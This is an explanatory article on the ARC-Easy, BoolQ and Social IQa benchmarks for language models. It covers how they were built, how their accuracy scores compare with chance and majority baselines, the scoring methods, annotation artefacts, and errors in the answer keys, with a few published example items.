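# ARC-Easy, BoolQ and Social IQa: what the three benchmarks measure, how they were built, and what their scores can show

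## What the three benchmarks are and how a score is read

ARC-Easy, BoolQ and Social IQa are three sets of English questions for testing language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Each set is a benchmark, with fixed questions and answers, so anyone can test a model on it and compare the result with other models' results. ARC-Easy (2018) has school science questions. BoolQ (2019) has yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. Social IQa (2019), usually shortened to SIQA, asks about everyday situations and what the people in them want, feel or do next. All three are old by the standards of the field, and researchers now use them mainly to compare small models and models still in training.

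The table below has one item from each benchmark, taken from the paper that introduced it: *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* by Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) for ARC-Easy, *BoolQ* by Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), and *SOCIAL IQA* by Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019).

| Benchmark | Text that comes with the question (in brief) | Question | Answer key | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
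| ARC-Easy | none | Which property of air does a barometer measure? | pressure | speed, humidity, temperature |
| BoolQ | A passage on an ice hockey team, which has reached the Stanley Cup finals once and lost them to the Pittsburgh Penguins in 2016 | Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup? | no | yes |
| SIQA | Alex drops the meal she has just cooked, and it goes all over the floor | What will Alex want to do next? | mop up | taste the food, run around in the mess |

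To answer the barometer question, the model must have learned a particular fact in training, because the question doesn't include it. The hockey passage contains all the information needed but doesn't state the answer, so a reader has to infer that a team that lost its only final has never won the cup. Alex's question requires no particular fact, only a sense of what people do after a spill.

An item is one test question, together with its answer options and any passage or situation it refers to. The answer key is the option the dataset records as correct, and the distractors are the other options. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the key, and almost every published score on these benchmarks is an accuracy in per cent. The key records somebody's judgement, so where it is wrong or debatable, a model that gives a better answer is marked wrong.

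An accuracy score means little unless the reader knows what a model could score with no understanding. The chance score is the accuracy of random guessing, which is one in *k* for a question with *k* options. It is 50% on BoolQ, 33.3% on SIQA and about 25% on ARC-Easy, where a few questions have three or five options instead of four. On BoolQ, a model has to beat a higher figure, the majority baseline, because about 62% of the answers are "yes" and a program that always answers "yes" therefore scores about 62%. The other two benchmarks have no similarly common answer, since their options change from question to question.

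Similar scores can mean different things when benchmarks have different floors. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a family of models trained on a hobbyist's budget. The base model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) scored 54.76% on ARC-Easy and 49.82% on BoolQ. Its ARC-Easy score is 30 points above chance, so it has learned something that helps with school science. Its BoolQ score is no better than chance, and 12 points below that of the program that prints "yes".

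One can put such scores on a common footing by asking how much of the distance from the floor to 100% a model has covered:

(accuracy − floor) / (100 − floor)

A score of 55% on ARC-Easy is 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score. On SIQA, 55% is about a third of the way. On BoolQ, where the majority baseline is the floor, the result is negative because 55% is below that baseline. The top of the scale also needs some caution, because people do not reach 100%. When Sap and colleagues gave 900 SIQA test items to new crowd workers, the workers' answers matched the key 84% of the time.

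### From fine-tuning to prompting

Each benchmark came with training items: 33,410 for SIQA, about 9,400 for BoolQ and 2,251 for ARC-Easy. In 2019, before testing a model that had already learned from general text, researchers trained it further on these items, a step called fine-tuning.

Sap and colleagues did this with BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. They joined the situation, the question and one answer option into a single text and ran it through the model, and a small new layer on top turned the model's internal state into a score. They repeated this for the other two options and converted the three scores into probabilities. Training then adjusted the model so that the keyed option tended to score highest. After a few passes through the training items, BERT-large scored the keyed option highest on 64.5% of the SIQA test items.

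At the time, scores depended mostly on fine-tuning. Christopher Clark and colleagues tried a range of pre-trained models on BoolQ, and none beat the majority baseline before being fine-tuned on BoolQ's own items. Their best model, a BERT trained first on a large set of sentence pairs and then on BoolQ, reached 80.4% in 2019.

Today evaluators usually test a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not tuned to follow instructions, without changing its parameters. The evaluator writes each item as a prompt, a piece of text that stops where the answer should begin. The prompt may contain the item alone ("zero-shot") or a few solved items before it ("few-shot"). Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives zero-shot scores on all three benchmarks, while *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, uses five hand-picked examples. *Arkios*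 (2026) reports that a small English-Nepali model scored 68.5% on ARC-Easy with no examples and 72.5% with ten.

The evaluator then reads the answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations, in one of two ways.

In separate scoring, the evaluator places each option after the question, with the other options hidden, and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens (words or pieces of words). The evaluator often normalises these totals, correcting for each option's length or for how common its wording is. The option with the highest total then counts as the model's answer.

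In joint scoring, the prompt lists all the options, each labeled with a letter. The letter the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

With the barometer item, separate scoring amounts to four little texts, one ending in "speed", one in "pressure" and so on, and a comparison of how probable each ending is. For an option *a* made up of the tokens *a*₁, *a*₂, … after a question *q*, the total is

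log P(*a*₁ | *q*) + log P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) + …

Each term is the log-probability of the next token given everything before it. All the terms are zero or negative, so a long option tends to have a lower total than a short one, which is the reason for correcting for length. For BoolQ, the evaluator keeps the passage and question fixed and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Gu and colleagues call separate scoring the "completion/cloze formulation" and joint scoring the "multiple-choice formulation", names that many papers use. They trace separate scoring to the tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A list of lettered options is an odd prompt for a program that has only learned to continue text, and GPT-3 did much better without one. The choice of method can change a model's score by many points, so a score reported without its method is hard to use.

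The move away from fine-tuning also changed what a score measures. Scores in 2019 measured how well a model could learn a task from thousands of examples, while scores today measure how well it can do the task after general training, with a handful of examples at most. Old and new scores therefore cannot be compared directly. In 2025 the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 54.9% on SIQA. This was about ten points below the 2019 score of BERT-large, a model roughly eighty times smaller, but it does not mean BERT-large knew more about people.

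### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can choose the answer marked correct without having the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Researchers use a few terms to describe how this happens and how to detect it.

An annotation artefact is a pattern in how the items were written that gives away the answer. Suppose someone writing a science test words the correct options carefully and the wrong ones hastily. A question about why ice floats might then have the options "wind", "salt", "magnets" and "it is less dense than the liquid water around it". If many items look like this, a program that always picks the longest option will score well without any scientific knowledge. Fine-tuned models are especially likely to exploit artefacts, because they can pick up the pattern from thousands of training items.

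In a partial-input test, an experimenter hides part of every item and runs the model on the rest. For example, the experimenter might remove all the passages from a yes/no benchmark, leaving only questions like "is the lighthouse on Farrow Island still in use?" Accuracy should then fall to about the majority baseline. If it stays at 80%, the wording of the questions may be giving the answers away, but the model may also have learned the relevant facts in training. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

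An answer prior is a model's preference for an answer before it takes the question into account. Suppose Priya has just snapped a string on her cello, and the options for what she will do next include "go home" and "fit a new string". "Go home" is a very common phrase in English, so a model may give it the higher probability whatever has happened to the cello. This can happen even when the items are well written, because the preference comes from the text the model learned from. An artefact, by contrast, is in the items, and any model can use it.

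### How the three came to share a table

The three benchmarks were created separately, and BoolQ was the first to come into regular use. In 2019 Alex Wang and colleagues made it one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests with one overall score. Teams that competed on SuperGLUE routinely fine-tuned and tested their models on BoolQ. ARC-Easy and SIQA were not in the suite.

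Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported the Llama models' zero-shot scores on BoolQ, Social IQa and ARC-Easy in the first Llama paper, published in February 2023. They grouped the three with five other benchmarks under the heading of common sense reasoning. Much open research then built on Llama, and later reports often used the same tests.

The label "commonsense reasoning" suits SIQA well enough. It suits BoolQ poorly, because BoolQ tests reading, and ARC-Easy hardly better, because ARC-Easy tests facts learned at school, such as what a barometer measures. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (November 2026), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, still lists ARC-Easy and BoolQ under "commonsense reasoning" but omits SIQA, which fits the label best. To interpret an average "commonsense" score, a reader needs to know which benchmarks went into it.

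Among recent reports from large companies, *Gemma 3 Technical Report* has the full set. Its figures are for base models of four sizes, from one billion (1B) to 27 billion parameters, with separate scoring and a correction for length:

| Benchmark | Floor | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 (chance) | 73.0 | 82.4 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| BoolQ | 62 (always "yes") | 63.2 | 72.3 | 78.8 | 82.4 |
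| SIQA | 33.3 (chance) | 48.9 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 54.9 |

The smallest model is 48 points above the floor on ARC-Easy and about one point above it on BoolQ. On SIQA, a model 27 times as large scores only six points higher, though the scoring method is probably part of the reason. The Gemma team used the table mostly to check the new version against the previous generation, Gemma 2. It noted that the scores were close and found this encouraging because it had been working on other abilities. The report also mistakenly credits ARC to a 2019 paper by François Chollet, which introduced ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to ARC-Easy.

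Most of the other recent users work with small base models, as the builders of HobbyLM and Arkios do. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models that read text one byte at a time with models that read it in larger pieces, at sizes up to three billion parameters. Its question sets come from a suite of easier tests for base models released with *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model. They include SIQA and ARC, with ARC's Easy and Challenge scores averaged into one figure. Gu and colleagues explain that these tests are still used for such models because harder tasks, such as mathematics and programming, tend to produce less useful signals early in training and in small base models. Scores on multiple-choice questions can already show differences between weak models.

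For strong models, the problem is at the top of the scale. Gu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, at 98.8% on ARC-Easy, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) from the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind reports no scores on any of the three benchmarks. Its tables cover models tuned to follow instructions, most of them reasoning at length before they answer, and the tests include competition mathematics and graduate-level science. However, *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 model family, uses ARC-Easy to compare its own base models with two Gemma 4 base models and with others from Qwen, Olmo and elsewhere.

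## ARC-Easy: school science questions that a simple program could answer

ARC-Easy contains the questions left over from building a harder test. In 2018, Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) wanted science questions that programs could not answer just by matching words. Simple programs already answered many questions in existing exam sets correctly, so a team could raise its score by refining those programs without making progress on the hard questions. The researchers therefore collected 7,787 exam questions, named the collection the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), and ran two simple programs on all of them. The 2,590 questions that neither program answered correctly became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set.

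### The exam questions

Examiners wrote the questions for pupils in grades 3 to 9, who are typically 8 to 13 years old. Clark and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. They drew on 21 sources, including state exams from Massachusetts and New York and the international TIMSS tests. An anonymous provider, which they call "Mercury", supplied 5,128 questions, about two thirds of the pool. It supplied 65% of the Easy set, so any quirk in how it writes questions affects most of ARC-Easy.

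Two annotators sorted the whole pool by topic for Xu, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams*. With the Easy and Challenge sets taken together, 34.7% of the questions concern life science, 22.4% earth science and 17.0% matter. Astronomy, energy and forces account for most of the rest. Another 7.6% deal with scientific method, such as how to draw a conclusion from an experiment. (Some questions have two labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

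The Easy set has 2,251 training items, 570 development items for choosing a model's settings, and 2,376 test items. Its questions average 19 words, and its answer options average just under four.

### The two programs

Both programs come from an earlier system for New York science exams, which Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2016) described in *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions*. They use the same collection of web text, which contains about 50 billion tokens.

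The retrieval solver searches for a sentence that already states the answer. It works in four steps:

1. Join the question and one answer option into a search query.
2. Run the query through a search engine, and take the best-matching sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and at least one with the option.
3. Record the search engine's score for that sentence.
4. Repeat this for the other options, and choose the option with the highest score.

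For the barometer question, whose correct answer is "pressure", the program found several sentences like "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." These sentences contain the answer and most of the question's important words. A sentence about speed or humidity is unlikely to match as many of those words.

The co-occurrence solver never looks for a complete statement. It measures how strongly the words of the question go together with the words of each option, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words or short phrases *x* and *y*,

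PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ]

Here p(*x*) and p(*y*) are the probabilities of finding *x* and *y* in the text, and p(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding both within a stretch of ten words. The product p(*x*) p(*y*) is what p(*x*, *y*) would be if *x* and *y* occurred independently.

Suppose "barometer" has a probability of 0.00001 and "pressure" a probability of 0.0001. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together with a probability of 0.000000001. If the actual probability is 0.00000001, they appear together 10 times as often as chance predicts, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.3. Unrelated words have a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0, and words that appear together less often than chance predicts have a negative PMI.

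The program breaks the question and the option into single words, two-word and three-word phrases, and pairs of words with a gap between them. It then averages the PMI of every question piece with every option piece. In an example with invented numbers, "pressure" scores 2.3 with "barometer", 1.1 with "air" and 0.2 with "property", for an average of 1.2. If "speed" averages 0.4 with the same three words, the program chooses "pressure". In the real web text, "pressure" appeared unusually often near both "barometer" and "air", and the program got the item right.

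Another item went into the Challenge set because both programs failed on it. It asks what property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness, and the correct answer is luster, the way a surface reflects light. The web text had no sentence close to "a mineral's luster can be determined by looking at it", so the retrieval solver could not find the answer. The co-occurrence solver failed because "mineral" often appears near "hardness" and "mass". A pupil who knows what luster means can work out that it is visible, but neither program can perform that second step.

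### What "easy" means

An item belongs to ARC-Easy if at least one of the two programs answered it correctly. Grade level is not part of this rule, and it barely differs between the Easy and Challenge sets. Half of the items in each set come from exams for grades 8 and 9, and the average grade is 6.65 for Easy and 6.75 for Challenge.

"Easy" has several meanings, even among human measures of difficulty. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compares several ratings of 4,521 ARC questions from the Easy and Challenge sets combined. Some of the ratings came with the original exam questions: the school grade, a difficulty score from 1 to 3, and the type of thinking required, from remembering to evaluating. The ratings correlated only weakly with one another. Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, did worse on the harder questions by every measure, so each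 seems to capture a real aspect of difficulty.

On the Easy test items, the retrieval solver scored 74.48% and the co-occurrence solver 77.82%. For each item, at least one of them was right, so the amount by which their combined scores exceed 100% is the share of items both got right, about 52%. Only the retrieval solver was right on about 22%, and only the co-occurrence solver on about 26%.

These shares are approximate because of ties. When a program gave several options the same top score and the correct answer was among them, it received partial credit, such as half a point for a two-way tie. Ties also explain why the programs scored 1.02% and 2.03% on the Challenge test items instead of zero. The share of Easy items that both programs answered correctly without a tie is therefore probably a little below 52%.

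On the two test sets combined, the retrieval solver answered about 50% of the questions correctly and the co-occurrence solver about 53%. Either a search engine or a count of word pairs could therefore answer about half of a large sample of school science questions, twice as many as guessing would. The Challenge set was meant to exclude such questions, so they were put in ARC-Easy.

Some questions also ended up in the Easy set by chance. If neither program finds useful evidence for a four-option question, and each in effect picks at random, the probability that at least one picks the correct answer is 1 − (3/4)², or about 44%. An "easy" question may therefore have no helpful sentence anywhere on the web.

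A further test by Clark and colleagues supports the view that the labels depend heavily on the details of the filter. They ran the retrieval solver again with a different, much smaller collection of 14 million sentences about science. Its score on the Easy test items fell from 74.48% to 62.55%, while its score on the Challenge items rose from 1.02% to 20.26%. Its score over all the test questions was about 49%, almost the same as before, but it got different questions right. If the researchers had used the smaller collection from the start, many items would probably have ended up in the other set.

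Whether a question is labelled Easy or Challenge also depends on its answer options. If the mineral item had offered "smell" in place of "hardness", and some equally unlikely word in place of "mass", the co-occurrence solver might have got it right. In *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) turned ARC questions into questions without options. They merged the Easy and Challenge sets because the labels had depended on the options, and removing them can make a question easier or harder.

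Their work also shows that many of the questions make sense only as multiple choice. They first removed every question with wording such as "which of" or "best", which cut the pool by about half. One question they rejected asks what best describes skin. The answer is clear from the options "stiff", "flexible", "brittle" and "hard", but without them almost any description would do. On such questions a model has to choose the best of the given answers, which is harder when the evaluator hides the other options.

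### Early scores

Clark and colleagues tested several other systems on both sets in 2018. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on the test items.

| System (2018) | Easy | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver with the science sentences | 62.55 | 20.26 |
| TupleInference (matches facts taken from retrieved sentences) | 60.81 | 23.83 |
| DGEM (neural network) | 58.97 | 27.11 |
| DecompAttn (neural network) | 58.27 | 24.34 |
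| BiDAF (neural network) | 50.11 | 26.54 |
| TableILP (reasons over tables of science facts) | 36.15 | 26.97 |
| Random guessing | 25.02 | 25.02 |

None of the systems did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge set. On the Easy set, the neural networks scored between 50% and 59%, lower than a plain search did. The comparison somewhat favors the search, since many questions were put in the Easy set because a search had answered them correctly. The neural networks also started by searching for relevant sentences and could do little when that search found nothing useful. TableILP did not depend on retrieved sentences, but its tables covered too little of the subject.

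Models have since surpassed these scores. By 2021, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues had fine-tuned a model with 11 billion parameters that reached 92.7% on ARC-Easy and 81.4% on the Challenge set. The Easy questions were still easier for this very different kind of program, although the gap between the two sets shrinks when models can see all the options at once.

### Recall, with some reasoning

Current papers usually treat ARC-Easy as a test of knowledge. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), for example, describes it as a measure of "broad knowledge recall and relatively direct reasoning ability". This description is fair, but the best-known studies of the skills ARC questions require offer little direct support for it, because they covered only the Challenge set.

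In the first of these studies, part of the original ARC paper, Clark and colleagues listed the types of knowledge and reasoning that 100 Challenge questions required. The knowledge types included definitions, basic facts and the purpose of things, and the reasoning types included comparing two objects and combining several facts. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) revised both lists and wrote proper definitions for them in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*. At least three annotators then labeled each of 192 Challenge questions. The most common type of knowledge was "basic facts". The annotators agreed on the knowledge labels clearly more often than chance would predict, but they agreed on the reasoning labels no more often than chance.

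An example from the same paper helps explain the disagreement. A question asks how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another, and the correct answer is that they turn solar energy into chemical energy. Someone who has read that trees do this only has to match the fact to the option, but someone who has read only that plants do it must also know that trees are plants and combine the two facts. The type of reasoning a question requires therefore depends on what the reader already knows. The same is true of language models, so a question can test recall in one model and reasoning in another.

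The most direct evidence on ARC-Easy comes from *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* by Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), who studied twelve question sets. They treated ARC-Easy as a reading test and gave each item a passage from textbook material. They then separated the items that had a superficial clue from those that didn't. An item had such a clue if a small neural network could answer it from the first two words of the question, or if the answer was in the passage sentence most similar to the question. The researchers took 30 items from each group and judged the least skill a reader would need to pick the right option.

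Ten of the 60 ARC-Easy items were set aside because the passage did not contain enough information, and one because it was ambiguous. The table shows what the other 49 items required, next to the results for ARC-Challenge. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper, with the two groups added together.

| Skill needed, with the passage at hand | ARC-Easy (49 items) | ARC-Challenge (34 items) |
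|---|---|---|
| Matching words in the question and passage | 31 (63%) | 8 (24%) |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 8 (16%) | 9 (26%) |
| Knowledge from outside the passage | 9 (18%) | 14 (41%) |
| Mathematics or logic | 1 (2%) | 3 (9%) |

Word matching was enough to answer most of the Easy items, including 11 of the 21 that had no superficial clue. Only five of the 49 required combining information from more than one sentence. The samples are small and the researchers made the judgements themselves, but the difference between the two sets is large.

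Sugawara and colleagues gave the reader a passage, but language models are usually tested without one and have to recall the fact. The annotation therefore doesn't show that a language model can answer most of ARC-Easy by matching words. It suggests that one plainly stated fact is enough to answer most items, which is good evidence that ARC-Easy mainly tests recall.

Some exam questions require more than that. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), Clark, Etzioni and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by Aristo, a system that combined search with fine-tuned language models. The mistakes were on ARC questions and New York exam questions, some of them for grade 12. In 17 cases, the search had found no sentence that supported the right answer. Another eight were questions for which a stored fact is of little help. In one of them, a student gives different amounts of garlic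 to samples of a fungus, and the task is to name the independent variable. No textbook mentions this experiment, so the reader has to work out from the description what the student is changing. Another of the 30 questions was about roughly how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth. The search had found the correct figure, 27.3 days, but Aristo chose "365 days" instead of "30 days".

If ARC-Easy mostly tests recall, a model's score should depend on how much school science it has read. *Arkios* reports that its small model scored 64.2%, with a correction for answer length and no solved examples. It compares this with published scores of 55% to 57% for three open models of similar size from 2023 and 2024, which had learned from at least ten times as much text. *Arkios* attributes part of the lead to its training data, which consisted mostly of educational web pages and so resembled the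 exam questions. The paper does not check this by training a second model on other text, but the explanation is plausible. A higher score on ARC-Easy may therefore reflect a different choice of training text and not a generally more capable model.

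## BoolQ: yes/no questions that people typed into a search engine

Christopher Clark and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ARC, built BoolQ in 2019 from about 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, such as "is there a seat belt law in New Hampshire". Unlike the examiners who wrote the ARC-Easy questions, these users did not know the answers and were searching to find out. They also did not know that their questions would be used in a test.

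### From search query to test item

Most of the procedure comes from Natural Questions, an earlier Google collection that pairs real searches with Wikipedia pages. Only about 1% of its questions are yes/no questions, too few for a separate test, so the team gathered more in five steps:

1. Take anonymised Google queries of sufficient length, and keep those whose first word is "did", "do", "does", "is", "are", "was", "were", "have", "has", "can", "could", "will" or "would".
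2. Discard a query unless a Wikipedia page is among the first five search results.
3. Show the question to an annotator, who decides whether it is comprehensible, unambiguous and factual. The annotator does this before seeing the Wikipedia page.
4. Have the annotator search the page for a passage with enough information to answer the question. If there is none, the annotator marks the question as not answerable, and it drops out.
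5. Have the annotator mark the answer as "yes" or "no".

Each item includes only the chosen passage from the article. This avoids cases where two paragraphs of the same article support opposite answers, and it kept the text short enough for the models of the time. Passages average 108 tokens, and questions average about nine.

These steps produced about 13,000 items. The team then added about 3,000 yes/no questions from the Natural Questions training set to BoolQ's training set. One training question, about whether it is legal to break out of prison in Germany, must be one of these additions, because it begins with "legal" and the filter would have removed it.

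The final split has 9,427 training items, 3,270 development items and 3,245 test items. The answer is "yes" for 62.31% of the training items and 62.17% of the development items, which can inflate the score of a model that leans towards "yes". The imbalance was larger in two other collections of the time, QuAC and MS Marco, where the answer to about 80% of the yes/no questions was "yes".

Every question needs a Wikipedia page that answers it, so the questions cover subjects found in an encyclopedia. In a sample of 200 questions, 22% were about films, television and music, 22% about nature and science, 11% about sport and 10% about law and government.

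### Why the writers should not know the answer

Clark and colleagues wanted to test whether a model can work out what follows from a text. Researchers already tested this with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a text supports or contradicts a statement. Researchers usually made the items by showing crowd workers a text and asking them to write statements that were true or false according to it.

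Workers who have to write many false statements tend to settle on a routine, such as taking something from the text and adding "not", which leaves an annotation artefact. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) explain in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that models did surprisingly well on several datasets built this way without seeing the text, often because a single negation word revealed the answer.

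Search engine users can't leave this kind of clue, because they don't know the answer and so can't word the question to fit it. They also haven't seen the passage, so they have no reason to reuse its phrases. The annotators only had to answer the questions. Recognising that a passage answers a question through what it leaves out is fairly easy, whereas inventing such a question would take some ingenuity.

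The team also suspected that yes/no searches are naturally harder than average because people save them for more complicated matters. Someone who wants to know Barack Obama's year of birth would type "when was Obama born" rather than "was Obama born in 1962". This explanation is plausible, and simple yes/no questions like the Obama example were rare in the data.

Questions from real searches also have patterns that hint at the answer, but these are weak. In the sample of 200, the answer was "yes" for 74% of the questions about whether an event took place, but for 55% of those about whether something has a certain name or belongs to a certain category. "Yes" is also more likely when words from the question recur in the passage. Neither pattern helps much in predicting the answer, because "yes" is more common than "no" in every group, even when the question and passage share no words (51%).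 A BERT model that received only the questions barely beat the majority baseline.

### From the passage to the answer

The BoolQ team sorted a sample of items by the kind of inference needed to answer the question from the passage. The share in each category is approximate because the dataset changed slightly afterwards. In *Q. Can Knowledge Graphs be used to Answer Boolean Questions?*, Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2020) later sorted 200 mistakes by a fine-tuned BERT-large into the same categories, which shows what kinds of item that model got wrong.

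| Inference | Share of items (%) | Share of BERT's mistakes (%) | Example | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38.7 | 48.5 | Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame? The passage gives the year of his induction. | yes |
| By example | 11.8 | 3.5 | Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan? Three plants supply about 30% of the state's electricity. | yes |
| Factual reasoning | 8.5 | 6.0 | Was *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House? The filming location was Toronto, and the reader must know that the White House is elsewhere. | no |
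| Implicit | 8.5 | 19.5 | Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure? Aircraft designers try to bring one as close as possible to the other, which would be pointless if they were the same. | no |
| Missing mention | 6.6 | 14.0 | Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team? The passage mentions only that she took part in the trials. | no |
| Other inference | 25.9 | 8.0 | Is the sea snake the most venomous snake? The inland taipan has the most toxic venom of all snakes. | no |

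The question of whether the daughter of Bonnie Blair, an American speed skater, made the Olympic team takes several steps to answer. The passage says that Blair has a daughter, also called Blair, and that Blair Cruikshank competed over 500 metres at the 2018 United States Olympic trials. A reader has to recognise that these are the same person and know that skaters enter the trials to win a place on the team. The passage doesn't say whether she won one. But making the team is a much greater achievement than competing at the trials, and an encyclopedia article that mentions the trials would hardly leave it out, so the answer is "no".

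This conclusion is sensible but not certain. If a Wikipedia editor had added the sentence during the trials and never updated it, the passage would also be consistent with "yes". A strict reader would say that the passage doesn't settle the question, but BoolQ allows only "yes" or "no". Such items test a sense of what writers normally mention as well as the ability to understand what they wrote.

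The "implicit" items also depend on how people write, and both kinds appear about twice as often among BERT's mistakes as in the dataset. Paraphrases are also overrepresented among the mistakes, which is odd because they ought to be the easiest. The two teams may have drawn the line between "paraphrase" and "other inference" differently. Together, these two categories account for 65% of the items and 57% of the mistakes.

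### Reading or remembering

A model that has learned enough facts in training can answer many of the questions without the passage, such as whether Destin, Florida, is on the Gulf of Mexico or whether France has both a president and a prime minister. Most models probably do need the passage for the question about the career of Bonnie Blair's daughter. The type of inference a question requires is a poor guide to whether a model needs the passage. The Michigan question requires a small inference from the passage, but a model that has learned of any nuclear plant in Michigan can answer it without the passage or the inference. All of the passages come from Wikipedia, a common source of training text, so a large model's training data may include even the obscure facts.

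A strong model can easily answer some BoolQ questions from memory. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model drops a correct answer after reading a false text. It used questions, some of them from BoolQ, that another team had chosen because GPT-4 could easily answer them without a passage. Questions selected this way do not show how much of BoolQ a model could answer from memory.

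A model may follow the passage even when it learned a different answer in training. The clearest evidence comes from questions whose answers change over time, because the passage may be out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected such questions and used an automated web search to find the answers as of July 2025. Without the passages, the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, matched the current facts slightly more often than they matched BoolQ's key (by 2.67 percentage points). With the passages, which contain older information, they matched the key more often, by 12.22 points.

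The correct answer to a BoolQ item is the one the passage supports, even if the facts have since changed, which is right for a test of reading. A high score can come from careful reading, from knowledge that happens to agree with the passage, or from both. Ordinary items can't show which, because reading and prior knowledge lead to the same answer.

### One annotator per item

Labeling was expensive because annotators had to search entire articles and read closely. Clark and colleagues had only one annotator label most items so that they could afford more of them. To check these labels, three of the researchers answered 110 randomly chosen items themselves and settled disagreements by discussion. The labels matched their answers 90% of the time. Of the 11 mismatches, six were ambiguous or debatable cases, and in the other five the annotator had misunderstood the passage.

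A sample of 110 gives only a rough estimate. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 110) ≈ 0.056

or about 5.6 percentage points either way. The key might agree with careful readers on as few as 84% of all items or as many as 96%. On the test set, this is the difference between about 500 doubtful items and about 140.

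The same 90% is the source of BoolQ's well-known figure for human accuracy. It is the rate at which the key matched the answers that the three authors agreed on, so it measures label quality as much as human skill. Researchers normally measure human accuracy by giving the items to new people and comparing their answers with the key, as Sap and colleagues did for SIQA. A model that always gave the authors' answer would score about 90% on BoolQ, because it would be marked wrong wherever the annotator had disagreed with them.

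A second estimate of human accuracy, obtained in the usual way, comes from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Crowd workers first practised on 30 items, and those who did at least as well as the median worker took the real test. Five workers answered each item, and the majority answer matched BoolQ's key 89.0% of the time. This figure is based on 100 of the 3,245 test items, as Declerck and colleagues point out, so its margin of error is about six points.

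By 2023, the five best systems on the SuperGLUE leaderboard scored between 90.5% and 92.4% on BoolQ. Both human figures are too imprecise to show that these systems had overtaken people. Some of the remaining points are also hard to interpret, because when the answer key is wrong, a system gains a point by making the same mistake as the annotator.

Dzendzik and colleagues later examined 200 of BERT's mistakes and judged that the answer key was wrong in about 6% of them and that the passage gave too little evidence in another 8%. These shares don't apply to the whole dataset, because items with a wrong key are more likely to end up among a model's mistakes. The 200 were about a third of the mistakes in one run on the development set, so the 6% corresponds to about 36 items, or 1% of that set. This is a minimum, since it leaves out wrong keys that BERT matched. The original check found a much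 higher rate, five errors in 110 items, but a count of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 10%.

Dzendzik and colleagues and Declerck and colleagues cite the same error. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer is marked "yes", although according to the passage shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The annotator probably meant "yes, you can use it" and overlooked the word "bad". In another item, the marked answer treats Hindi as India's national language, even though according to the passage the constitution declares no national language.

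Some of the other criticisms are less convincing. Declerck and colleagues object to the answer "yes" for whether a redback spider's bite can kill, because they see no evidence for it in the passage. But the passage reports no deaths from redback bites since an antivenom arrived in 1956, which suggests there were some before. Dzendzik and colleagues count "no" as an error for "are all world cup matches played in russia", since the passage is about the 2018 tournament. But "no" is correct if the question is about World Cups in general, and nobody can ask the person who typed it which they meant.

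Having a second annotator check every question would have caught many of these cases. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) collected edited versions of BoolQ questions and had three workers answer each one, with "cannot be inferred from the paragraph" as an option. They dropped the questions on which the workers disagreed or that most of them considered unanswerable. BoolQ's own annotators could also reject a question, but nobody checked their decisions.

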